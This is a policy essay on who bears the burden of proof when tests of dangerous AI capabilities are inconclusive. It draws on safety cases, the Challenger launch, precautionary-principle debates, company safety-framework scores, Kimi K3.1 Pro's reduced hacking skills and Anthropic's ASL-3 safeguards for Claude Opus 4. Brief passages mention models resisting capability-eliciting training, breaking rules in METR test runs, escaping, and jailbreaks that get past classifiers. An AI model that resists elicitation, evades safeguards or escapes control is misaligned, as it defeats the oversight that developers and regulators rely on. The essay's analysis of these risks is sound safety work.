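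The wet-lab trial with 153 beginners shows how much it matters who bears the burden. Suppose the threshold is that models at least double the share of beginners who complete the laboratory workflow. The trial's estimate was 0.79 times, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. An evaluator who had to show that the models crossed the threshold would fail because the estimate is below 1, and a developer who had to show that they did not would fail because the interval includes 2. A developer who only had a duty to test could go ahead.

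A duty to test gives a developer little reason to test well, because a weak test that finds nothing is as useful to it as a strong one. A developer that must persuade a sceptical reviewer needs a test that would probably have found the danger if it existed. The duty to test still has some value, since it creates evidence that others can examine and criticise.

### Hard tests and easy tests

In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, from Cotra and Piper's podcast, Luca Righetti recommends spending less time proving that today's models are safe and more time finding out how to tell whether tomorrow's are dangerous. A high score on a test of facts that anyone could look up doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous, because sceptics can dismiss it. Passing a test that demands real expertise would be more convincing.

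Andrea Miotti and Wasil instead called for affirmative evidence of safety, meaning the developer must give positive reasons to believe the risk is acceptably low. Wasil argued elsewhere that it isn't enough for tests to find no dangerous capabilities.

These positions call for different tests. Someone who has to prove danger needs tasks so hard that only a dangerous model could do them. Failing an easy task is better evidence of inability than failing a hard one, so proving safety requires tasks easy enough for any dangerous model to do.

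Suppose 99 percent of dangerous models and 60 percent of safe ones pass an easy test, while 50 percent of dangerous models and 1 percent of safe ones pass a hard test. Before testing, a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and the two tests err independently.

| Result | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Fails the easy test | 0.3% |
| Passes the hard test | 85% |
| Passes the easy test and fails the hard one | 8.5% |

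A model that passes the easy test and fails the hard one is almost as likely to be dangerous as it was before anyone tested it. Each test works well for its own purpose, but together they provide very little information about models between the two levels. Harder tests would still be useful under either rule because they could provide a convincing warning, but a developer can't rely on them alone to show safety.

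### How a safety case carries the burden

A developer can meet the burden of persuasion with a safety case. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise. The developer states an objective, such as a maximum level of risk, and argues in writing that the system meets it, giving the evidence for those arguments and the conditions under which they hold. Someone else reviews the case, and a board or regulator then decides.

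Safety cases spread through energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Companies in these industries had followed detailed design rules, which critics thought gave them too little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence that they work. Critics of safety cases say they can create false confidence, because an adequate case is very difficult to write or review.

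A frontier safety framework can supply part of the developer's argument, but the developer also has to explain why a model below the framework's capability thresholds would be safe to release.

How much the developer has to show depends on the objective. Buhl and colleagues give the example of keeping the chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in 10 million per year. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, use 0.1 percent over the period of use as an example. Suppose that period is a year, and that tests leave a 2.2 percent chance that the model is dangerous. To meet the 0.1 percent limit, the developer has to show that the chance of a dangerous model causing a catastrophe that year is below about 4.5 percent. For the stricter limit, that chance has to be below about one in 220,000. Capability tests can't establish that probability, so the developer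 would need evidence about attackers, safeguards and other obstacles to an attack.

### The argument from inability

The simplest safety case is that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument. To make it, testers identify ways people or the model could cause a catastrophe, then design proxy tasks. The developer has to support five claims.

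| Claim | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| A model that cannot do the proxy tasks cannot cause the catastrophe | Another route to the same harm does not require those tasks |
| The model fails the tasks even after training on them | It passes some tasks, or passes them some of the time |
| Training would bring out the ability if the model had it | The training data are poor, or the model resists the training |
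| The model remains unable to do the tasks while in use | Users train it further, or it learns from its work |
| The testers are good enough at finding dangerous uses compared with attackers and the model | Attackers build better software around the model, or the model finds an unexpected plan |

This argument can fail at several points when results are inconclusive. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can't claim that they fail its proxy tasks. But passing doesn't prove that the models are dangerous either, since a model might do every proxy task and still lack something else that an attacker needs.

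It was unclear what GPT-5.6 Sol's scores meant. METR's estimates varied widely depending on how it counted the runs in which the model broke the rules, so a developer could not have used them to support a precise claim about what the model was unable to do.

Clymer and colleagues recommend supervised fine-tuning, in which people perform the tasks and the developer trains the model on their demonstrations. If the model still fails, this is strong evidence that it lacks the ability, at least by the methods demonstrated, though it might have succeeded by another method or with more varied examples. Failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, is weaker evidence because this training doesn't directly encourage the model to explore intelligently. When Clymer and colleagues wrote, researchers had a poor understanding of the conditions under which fine-tuning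 reveals an ability.

Doubts about separate claims also add up. If each of the five has a 95 percent chance of being true, and they are independent, the whole argument has a 77 percent chance of holding. If confidence in the claim about training falls to 70 percent, this drops to 57 percent. The other 43 percent is the chance that the argument fails to show that the model is safe, not the chance that the model is dangerous. If the developer bears the burden of persuasion, a 43 percent chance of failure may be enough to stop the release.

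A large margin of safety makes the argument stronger. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model can do only the easiest ones, small errors in elicitation matter less. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues also allows for a year of improvements in prompts and surrounding software, and for further training with a tenth of the original training compute. Once users could exceed these allowances, the developer would have to write a new case.

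Barnett and Thiergart note that safety cases also often assume evaluators will see weaker forms of a dangerous ability before the full ability appears. If abilities emerge without such warnings, a comfortable safety margin in one model is weak evidence that the next model will have one.

Developers can't argue indefinitely that their models lack dangerous capabilities. Clymer and colleagues think that AI able to automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have some of them. OpenAI can already no longer make this argument about Astra in cybersecurity, because it found that the model had reached the Critical level. A developer in that position must argue that safeguards contain the model, or that it can be trusted not to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues compare models covered by these three arguments to an infant who is unable to steal a diamond, an imprisoned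 robber who can't reach it, and an honest person who wouldn't take it.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a safety case is harder to make for an AI system than for an aircraft. Aircraft engineers work from a precise specification, and their case largely holds until the next design change. AI developers discover what a model can do after training it, and new prompts or tools can change its capabilities. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not control when that model changes. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to update the case continuously, so a developer would have to meet its burden again whenever new evidence undermined an old claim.

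They also note that AI developers often have no reliable safety standard to compare a model with. Many developers argue instead that their model is no worse than an existing system, even if nobody ever certified that system as safe. This claim is easier to support, but it does not address whether the existing system's risk was acceptable.

A developer writing its own safety case may leave out whatever it would rather not consider. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, and that regulators fund this work so that it receives at least as much expert effort as the safety case. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed, a review by Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern and proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases. The experts who write a risk case produce evidence of danger, but they don't have to prove it. If they raise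 a serious doubt that the developer can't answer, the developer has not met its burden of proof.

### The Challenger launch

Organisations can reverse the burden of persuasion without changing any written rule. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) documented an example. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They worried that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C), and forecasters expected an air temperature of about 26 degrees (−3 °C) at launch.

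The evidence was inconclusive. After the flight at 53 degrees, engineers had found jet-black grease between the O-rings, a sign that hot gas had leaked past the first seal. But they had also found soot after a flight at 75 degrees. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, argued that the leak in the colder flight was much worse. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and knew only that conditions were moving away from the company's experience.

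George Hardy, a NASA official, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. A senior manager, Jerry Mason, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later the company approved the launch. Challenger broke apart shortly after lift-off the next day, killing all seven people on board.

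Contractors normally had to certify that their equipment was ready to fly. Lund testified that the roles had switched that evening, and that he realised it only days later. Thiokol's staff had looked for a way to prove to NASA that the boosters would fail but, he said, "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Boisjoly quoted a colleague as saying they had had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe.

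Nobody could have proved that every seal would fail, because, as the physicist and commission member Richard Feynman pointed out, five of them did not fail even on Challenger's last flight. But a launch can be far too dangerous even when not every seal is certain to fail. If six seals each have a one in six chance of failing independently, the chance that at least one fails is 67 percent.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, NASA officials said they had not accepted the recommendation because the engineers' data "didn't hold together". That was a reasonable criticism of an attempt to prove that the seals would fail, but a poor reason to launch, since the gaps in the data also meant that nobody had shown the seals would work in such cold.

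The reversed burden was only one cause of the decision. The commission also found that the most senior managers did not know about the engineers' objections or the recent problems with the seals, and it considered it highly unlikely that these managers would have launched if they had known all the facts. AI developers risk the same reversal in meetings held shortly before a planned release. A written policy may require the company to show that a model is safe, but if managers ask the safety team to prove that the model is dangerous, the team bears the burden in practice.

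### Evidence before verification

By September 2026 much of the discussion had turned to outside groups that would verify companies' safety cases and their promises to slow down. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that this was premature. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, was concerned mainly with the risk of people losing control of AI. No company had made public claims covering all the important questions about that risk, and most of the claims companies did make were too vague to confirm or refute.

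Cotra therefore wanted companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence before anyone tried to verify claims about safety. Investigators would work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them. They would then publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other companies could learn from it, independent scientists could form their own views, and the public could tell whether the evaluators were competent.

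This complicates Wasil's proposal. Without agreed methods for measuring a risk, ordering a developer to prove that the risk is low may produce only a long document full of judgements that nobody can check. A duty to produce evidence is more practical at first. But it doesn't determine what happens to a model in the meantime, so it can't replace a rule about who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

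METR's November report on Anthropic showed how hard it is to publish evidence of this kind. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the report's many redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up their own research, which would increase the risk. A regulator could review such evidence in confidence, which would let the developer make its case without publishing its methods but would exclude the independent scientists whose judgement Cotra wanted.

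### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI's leaders now accept much of the argument for placing the burden on developers. According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that developers should not train AI systems unless they can make a strong case that the systems will stay under human control. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI now writes safety cases before major reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. The company therefore has to argue for safety before the model is finished.

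On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. Developers would agree on a series of capability limits and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Common standards would also keep cautious companies from losing ground to careless competitors. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) notes that OpenAI paused training its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

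OpenAI's proposal does not settle who would judge the safeguards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, says the proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments might play. If each company assesses its own safeguards, it has to make a case for them but doesn't have to persuade anyone outside the company.

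Altman and Brockman suggest setting the limits mainly by perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and better prediction lowers the number toward 1. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports that the logarithm of perplexity on text kept out of training fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and less than 2.2.

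Under most frontier safety frameworks, the duty to add safeguards depends on evidence that a model has reached a dangerous level, so an inconclusive test may leave nobody with a clear duty to act. A perplexity limit would avoid this problem by requiring the developer to make its case whether or not anyone had found a dangerous capability. But perplexity doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

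The measure also misses a lot of progress because it reflects pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while much of a model's ability comes from later training. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed nearly three years of improvement. Scores are also hard to compare between companies that use different data or divide text into tokens differently. InfoCom reports that Pachocki recognises both problems, and that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

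Developers might also find a perplexity limit easy to get around. A company close to the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and use reinforcement learning to make the model more capable, without having to show that its safeguards were adequate. Requiring a safety case before every major reinforcement learning run, as OpenAI says it already does for its own, would prevent much of this.

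## Whether doubt should mean release, as it means acquittal in court

A criminal court that is still in doubt at the end of a trial acquits the defendant. The people Akash Wasil criticised wanted much the same rule for AI models, under which a model would be released if doubt remained.

### The case for carrying on

The best argument for releasing a model when in doubt is about freedom. Building software is lawful, and someone who wants to stop a lawful activity should have to give a reason that others can examine. Suspicions are easy to raise, and nobody can show that a new technology will never do harm. If suspicion were enough, anyone who could think of a danger, including a competitor with a commercial motive, could stop any project. An official who can halt a project without proving anything is also hard to challenge in court.

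The rule also gives evaluators a reason to look for better evidence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes Luca Righetti's advice to start from a result that would clearly persuade policymakers to pause development, and then "think backwards" to tests that are both practical and convincing. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. A defender of the rule would say that development should continue until someone produces evidence of that quality.

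### Why courts acquit

Most of the reasons criminal courts acquit when in doubt apply poorly to AI models. One reason is the severity of punishment. In *In re Winship* (1970), the US Supreme Court required proof beyond reasonable doubt partly because a convicted person may lose their liberty and will certainly be stigmatised. Delaying a model's release doesn't imprison or stigmatise anyone, although it can be expensive.

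Another reason courts acquit when in doubt is that the state has more power than most defendants. Prosecutors have police and laboratories and can compel witnesses, while many defendants can barely afford a lawyer. A heavy burden on the prosecution partly makes up for this. With a frontier model, the developer usually has the advantage because it controls most of the evidence. The argument is somewhat stronger when a government acts against a small developer.

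Defendants also have a right not to be punished for something they did not do. Developers and users have rights too, though weaker ones in this context. An American appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is much less clear whether this protection extends to model weights, which people can't read as they can source code. If it does, the legal case for a right to release would be strongest for published weights, where a mistake is hardest to correct.

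A trial concerns a past act, whereas a developer is deciding about harm that its own decision could cause or prevent. Acquitting a guilty person does not cause the crime, although it may leave that person free to commit another. A court also has to end the case, because keeping someone under accusation indefinitely would be unfair. Scottish juries long had a third verdict, "not proven", but it freed the defendant just as "not guilty" did. A developer, by contrast, can delay release and look at the model again in a month.

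The analogy to acquittal is strongest when it concerns the rights of developers and users. Those rights are a good reason to limit how long a halt can last without new evidence, but not to release every model whose danger is unproven.

### What the law does about future danger

Judges who must predict danger don't always require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Under the US Bail Reform Act of 1984, a judge can jail a defendant before trial if the government shows by "clear and convincing evidence", a lower standard, that no conditions of release would reasonably protect the public. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), reasoning that such detention was regulation, not punishment. For some serious charges, the law presumes that the defendant is dangerous, and the defendant has to produce evidence to the contrary. But the burden of persuasion stays with the government,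 so a defendant whose dangerousness remains in doubt should not be detained on that ground.

American law has the opposite default for new medicines. The Food and Drug Administration must refuse an application if tests show that a drug is unsafe, and also if they "do not show that such drug is safe". An inconclusive safety trial therefore keeps the drug off the market.

When there is doubt, courts acquit the defendant, but drug regulators withhold approval. These defaults differ mainly because the first protects a person's liberty and the second concerns a product. An unreleased AI model is more like the drug in this respect. The comparison shows that no general principle of law requires release when there is doubt, so lawmakers can decide whether to allow it. It does not prove that AI needs the same rule as drugs.

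### Precaution, weak and strong

The rule for medicines is an example of the precautionary principle, which developed mainly in environmental policy. Under its weak version, uncertainty does not excuse inaction. The UN's Rio Declaration (1992) applies this to threats of serious or irreversible damage, where "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under the strong version, an activity may not go ahead until someone has shown that it is safe. The UN's World Charter for Nature (1982) comes close to this with a rule under which activities that pose a significant risk to nature "should not proceed" if their possible harmful effects are not fully understood.

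The weak version is enough to reject the purest form of the acquittal rule. A developer that accepts the weak version cannot refuse to add biology filters just because nobody has proved its model dangerous. It may still release the model with filters, but the weak version gives little guidance on how strict they should be.

Some proposals for AI treaties are close to the strong version. One, by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, would prohibit development above a level of "unacceptable risk" until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would ban training with more than 2.5 × 10^25 computing operations. A limit like Bilge's doesn't depend on evaluations, so inconclusive results would not affect it, but it could also stop harmless models. Developers could not currently meet a requirement to prove safety through evaluations alone. *International Agreements on AI Safety*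 quotes AISI's statement that evaluations cannot yet serve as certification that a system is safe.

### Sunstein's objection

The strong version of the precautionary principle prohibits any step that might cause serious harm until someone has shown the step to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this forbids every option, including the precautions the principle is supposed to support, because stopping an activity can also cause serious harm. A regulator that keeps a drug off the market may protect some patients from side effects while leaving others to die untreated. Nobody can show that either choice is safe, so the principle rules out both approving the drug and refusing it.

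Sunstein thought that people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. They focus most on dangers that come easily to mind, and they mind losing what they have more than missing a gain. Someone worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks may see only the danger of releasing a model, while someone who works in computer defence may think first of the flaws it would have found before attackers did.

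In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel replied that the principle gives usable advice once someone specifies how bad the harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed and what the precaution is. Steel added two conditions. The first, consistency, is that the same version of the principle must not forbid the precaution itself. The second, efficiency, is that among the precautions that pass this test, one should prefer those with lower costs and side effects.

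Steel's method might apply to a model with ambiguous biology results as follows. If a merely conceivable route to catastrophe justifies precautions, the principle forbids both release and delay, because one can always imagine a delay that leads to disaster. That standard of evidence is too weak to be useful. If the principle instead requires a scientifically plausible mechanism of harm, there is one for release, since the model might guide a beginner through steps that previously needed an expert. Such a mechanism is harder to describe for a six-week delay, so the principle can recommend the delay without contradicting itself. If filters would protect the public equally well, the efficiency condition favours them. An indefinite halt by one careful company would be harder to justify, because a careless rival could plausibly take the lead.

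Steel's reply is a good answer to the charge that the principle is incoherent. It requires people to judge the dangers of releasing and of halting by the same standard, but it does not end the disagreement about AI, since they still disagree about which of these mechanisms are plausible.

Another defender, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, limits the principle to certain cases. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argued that it makes sense to choose the option with the least bad worst case when the probabilities are unknown, the alternatives could end in catastrophe, and people care little about what they might gain beyond the cautious option. The last condition is hard to meet for AI, because someone who expects advanced models to cure major diseases cares a great deal about those gains. But a delay of a few weeks would put few of these benefits at risk.

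Sunstein accepted some forms of precaution. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he argued that when a harm would be irreversible, it can be worth giving something up to keep other options open. For AI models, it therefore matters which decisions a developer could later reverse.

### What counts as the status quo

The rule "carry on until someone shows cause" favours the status quo, but people can describe the status quo in different ways. A developer midway through a training run may see continued training as normal and a halt as the intervention. To people outside the company, the status quo is that nobody has the model, and releasing it is the intervention.

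American chemicals law shows how much can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, tens of thousands of chemicals already in use stayed on the market unless the Environmental Protection Agency showed that they posed an unreasonable risk. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, but an appeals court struck down most of it in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that milder rules would be inadequate. Since Congress amended the Act in 2016, the agency has had to make a finding about each new chemical's risk before the chemical can enter the market.

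A developer can check whether it is favouring the status quo out of habit by asking whether the same evidence would justify switching the model on if it were already off. If not, the developer needs some other reason to leave it running. One possible reason is that customers who have built products around a model lose more when it disappears than they would have lost by never having it. Nobody has yet built products around an unreleased model, so the world without the model is the better baseline for a first release.

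The baseline for judging a model's added risk changes as competitors release their own models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that several companies measure risk against what rivals offer. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had similarly dangerous models without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little risk. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But if each company uses the others as its baseline, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

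### What a developer can undo

The default of carrying on has different consequences at each stage of a model's development and use.

| Decision | What carrying on in doubt involves | What stopping later can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model may become more capable than the version evaluators tested | The developer can save the model and resume later, but cannot undo a theft or an escape |
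| Internal use | Staff rely on the model, perhaps to build its successor | The developer can end access, but has to recheck the work the model did |
| Controlled service | Outsiders use the model under filters and monitoring | The developer can end access, but harm already done remains |
| Published weights | Anyone can copy and modify the model | Almost nothing, because the copies remain in use |

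The case for continuing training in a secure environment is fairly strong, provided the developer keeps testing. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic specified how often it would repeat its evaluations in both time and computing power. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on this point. A developer that continues training without a schedule for new tests may rely on results from a much weaker version of the model.

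A hypothetical calculation shows how much reversibility matters for a release. Suppose a dangerous model would do 30 units of harm a month, and withholding a safe one would do 10 units of harm in total. If the developer offers the dangerous model as a service, then notices the danger and withdraws it after two months, the harm is 60 units. If it publishes the weights and people use them for three years, the harm is 1,080 units. By the earlier threshold formula, launching the service is worthwhile if the chance of danger is below about 14 percent, but publishing the weights is worthwhile only below about 0.9 percent. A model with a 2.2 percent chance of being dangerous could therefore be released as a service but not as downloadable weights.

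Publishing weights also lets researchers study them and companies run them privately. In this example, the loss from withholding a safe model's weights would have to be about 24 instead of 10 to justify publishing them at a 2.2 percent chance of danger.

The advantage of a service depends on how quickly its developer notices harm. If noticing takes a year instead of two months, the limit for launching the service falls from 14 percent to 2.7 percent. Withdrawing a service also does nothing about a pathogen that someone has already made with its help, so for dangers like that, launching a controlled service can be nearly as irreversible as offering a download.

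### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI had to make this decision about Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with strong hacking skills. The company announced in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* that the model was available immediately through its own services and that the weights would follow by 4 November.

Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily during its later training. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the public release, Moonshot removed both but kept general coding tasks.

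Moonshot then measured the effect with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code chosen by the model despite the usual defences. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3 percent.

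The removals doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But they cut only about a sixth of the 57-point gain in score that the model would otherwise have made over its predecessor. Attackers can also make more than three attempts, and anyone who has the weights can train the model on security material again. Removing training data still has an advantage over filtering the model's answers, because users who run the weights themselves can leave the filter out.

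Moonshot justified its decision by arguing that the model would add little to what already existed. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open weights would help defenders inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. Maier considers this a serious argument but notes that outsiders can't check the comparison because it relies on Moonshot's internal test.

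The comparison also treats closed and open models as equally available to attackers, although only the developer of a closed model can still block users or withdraw it. A fairer baseline is another downloadable model. Moonshot reports that V4.1-Flash, an open model from its rival DeepSeek, scored 85.7 percent on the same test, which supports the claim that K3.1 Pro added little. But the next developer can cite K3.1 Pro to argue that its own model adds little. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports AISI's estimate that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. AISI called the misuse risk from open models' growing hacking skills "persistent and irreversible".

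The model's high score of 81 percent on Moonshot's test showed that it could exploit software flaws, but it was still uncertain how much harm the published weights would add. Because Moonshot offered the service before publishing the weights, it had up to 12 days to cancel publication. Developers could use a longer interval to let outside evaluators test a model before its weights become public.

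### What companies promise about halting

Most frameworks include some provision for stopping. Stelling and colleagues graded these provisions for firmness and completeness. For full marks, a company had to promise to pause development or deployment whenever it could not show that its safeguards met the required level. It also had to explain how it would stop before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a model already in use.

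No company scored above 50 percent, the grade for a partial approach with important gaps.

| Company | Score | What Stelling and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | Promises to halt further development at its Critical level, but does not cover withdrawing a released model |
| Anthropic | 50% | Promises to pause training of more capable models and mentions withdrawal as a last resort, but is less firm about deployment |
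| Meta | 50% | Promises to stop development if safeguards fail, but only for models that "uniquely enable" a threat |
| xAI | 50% | "May" temporarily shut a system down if the risks are "material and unjustifiable" |
| Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft, NVIDIA | 25% | Address the subject only in part |
| Google DeepMind, Naver | 10% | Barely address it |
| Cohere | 0% | Does not address it |

The grade for Anthropic is for its policy of May 2025, and in February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

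The companies did better at describing how they make decisions. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent on their procedures for approving or stopping development and deployment, and six of those scored 75 percent. Final authority usually rests with senior executives. OpenAI's framework, for example, makes the company's leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". Readers can often find out who will decide, but not what they will do if the evidence is unclear.

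These scores measure written promises, not conduct. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may be more careful in practice than its framework requires, or may not do what it promised. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. The scores also involve judgement, and SaferAI, the group behind the study, had helped G42 write its framework.

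A company's framework could earn full marks and still leave open what happens after an inconclusive capability test, because the grading standard calls for a halt only once a model has reached a threshold that requires safeguards. To close this gap, the framework would have to treat a model as having reached a threshold whenever the company cannot rule that out.

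## Releasing with stronger safeguards while the question is open

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) required the company to show that a new model was sufficiently far below its capability thresholds. If it couldn't, Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", add the safeguards for that threshold, and check that the model did not also need the next set.

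This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer and makes release with added safeguards the default decision. It is less clear about the standard of proof, because it gives no number for "sufficiently far".

This middle course begins with a trigger, such as a score near the threshold or a jump in ability since the last model. The developer then classifies the model provisionally, treating it as if it had crossed the threshold without claiming that it has. It releases the model with the safeguards its framework requires for that classification and keeps gathering evidence while people use it. The developer later either confirms the classification or removes the safeguards.

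### Claude Opus 4

To avoid the stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic would have had to map the most serious threats and get strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills. It would also have had to show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not draw those skills out, and forecast whether later improvements would change the results before the next round of testing. Anthropic wrote in its policy that there might be a "substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it could not rule the risk out.

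Anthropic had partly made its decision before it had the results. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the biology threshold, but expected later models to come close. It therefore decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and it expected to need practice in running them.

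Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports mixed results for Opus 4 in biology.

| Test | Level set in advance | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants plan how to acquire a biological weapon | Up to 2.8 times the internet-only score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% |
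| Long virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, but so was Sonnet 3.7 |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better on 17 of the 33 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | A workable design that also evades screening | Managed one or the other, never both |

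In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 percent. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. The ratio between the two average scores, 2.53, was below the limit Anthropic considered acceptable, but the groups were small. If the internet group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the ratio would have been about 2.9, over the limit. Anthropic considered the result too close to the limit to rule the capability out.

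Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned Opus 4 over three days. They found substantially more risk than before in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but they also found that the model made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers said the model performed in a qualitatively different way from any they had tested.

Anthropic concluded that it could not clearly rule out that the model needed the stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4, partly because the model scored clearly too low on four of six computational biology tasks.

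The company released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time without the new safeguards. Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the two virology tasks, within the range where Anthropic's rules required further evaluation. Anthropic relied on other evidence, including a ratio of 1.70 in the planning trial, although that trial used an earlier and probably less capable version of the model. The decision was defensible, but a stricter assessor could have called this result inconclusive too, so a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer is weaker when the developer also decides whether it has met that burden.

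### What the safeguards covered

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic thought an attacker would need a model's help repeatedly over a long period, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections on many different questions. It did not try to block single facts that anyone could look up.

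Slower systems looked for misuse afterward, and Anthropic paid outside researchers to report jailbreaks. It could also exempt vetted users from some of the blocking. Anthropic used more than 100 security measures to protect the weights from theft. One limits how fast data can leave its computers. Because the weights are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and the company would have a better chance of noticing. These security measures were meant to stop criminals, terrorists and most other attackers, but not states that target Anthropic specifically.

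Anthropic called the arrangement provisional and said it "may remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections" if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. It set no deadline for deciding and did not say what evidence would be enough.

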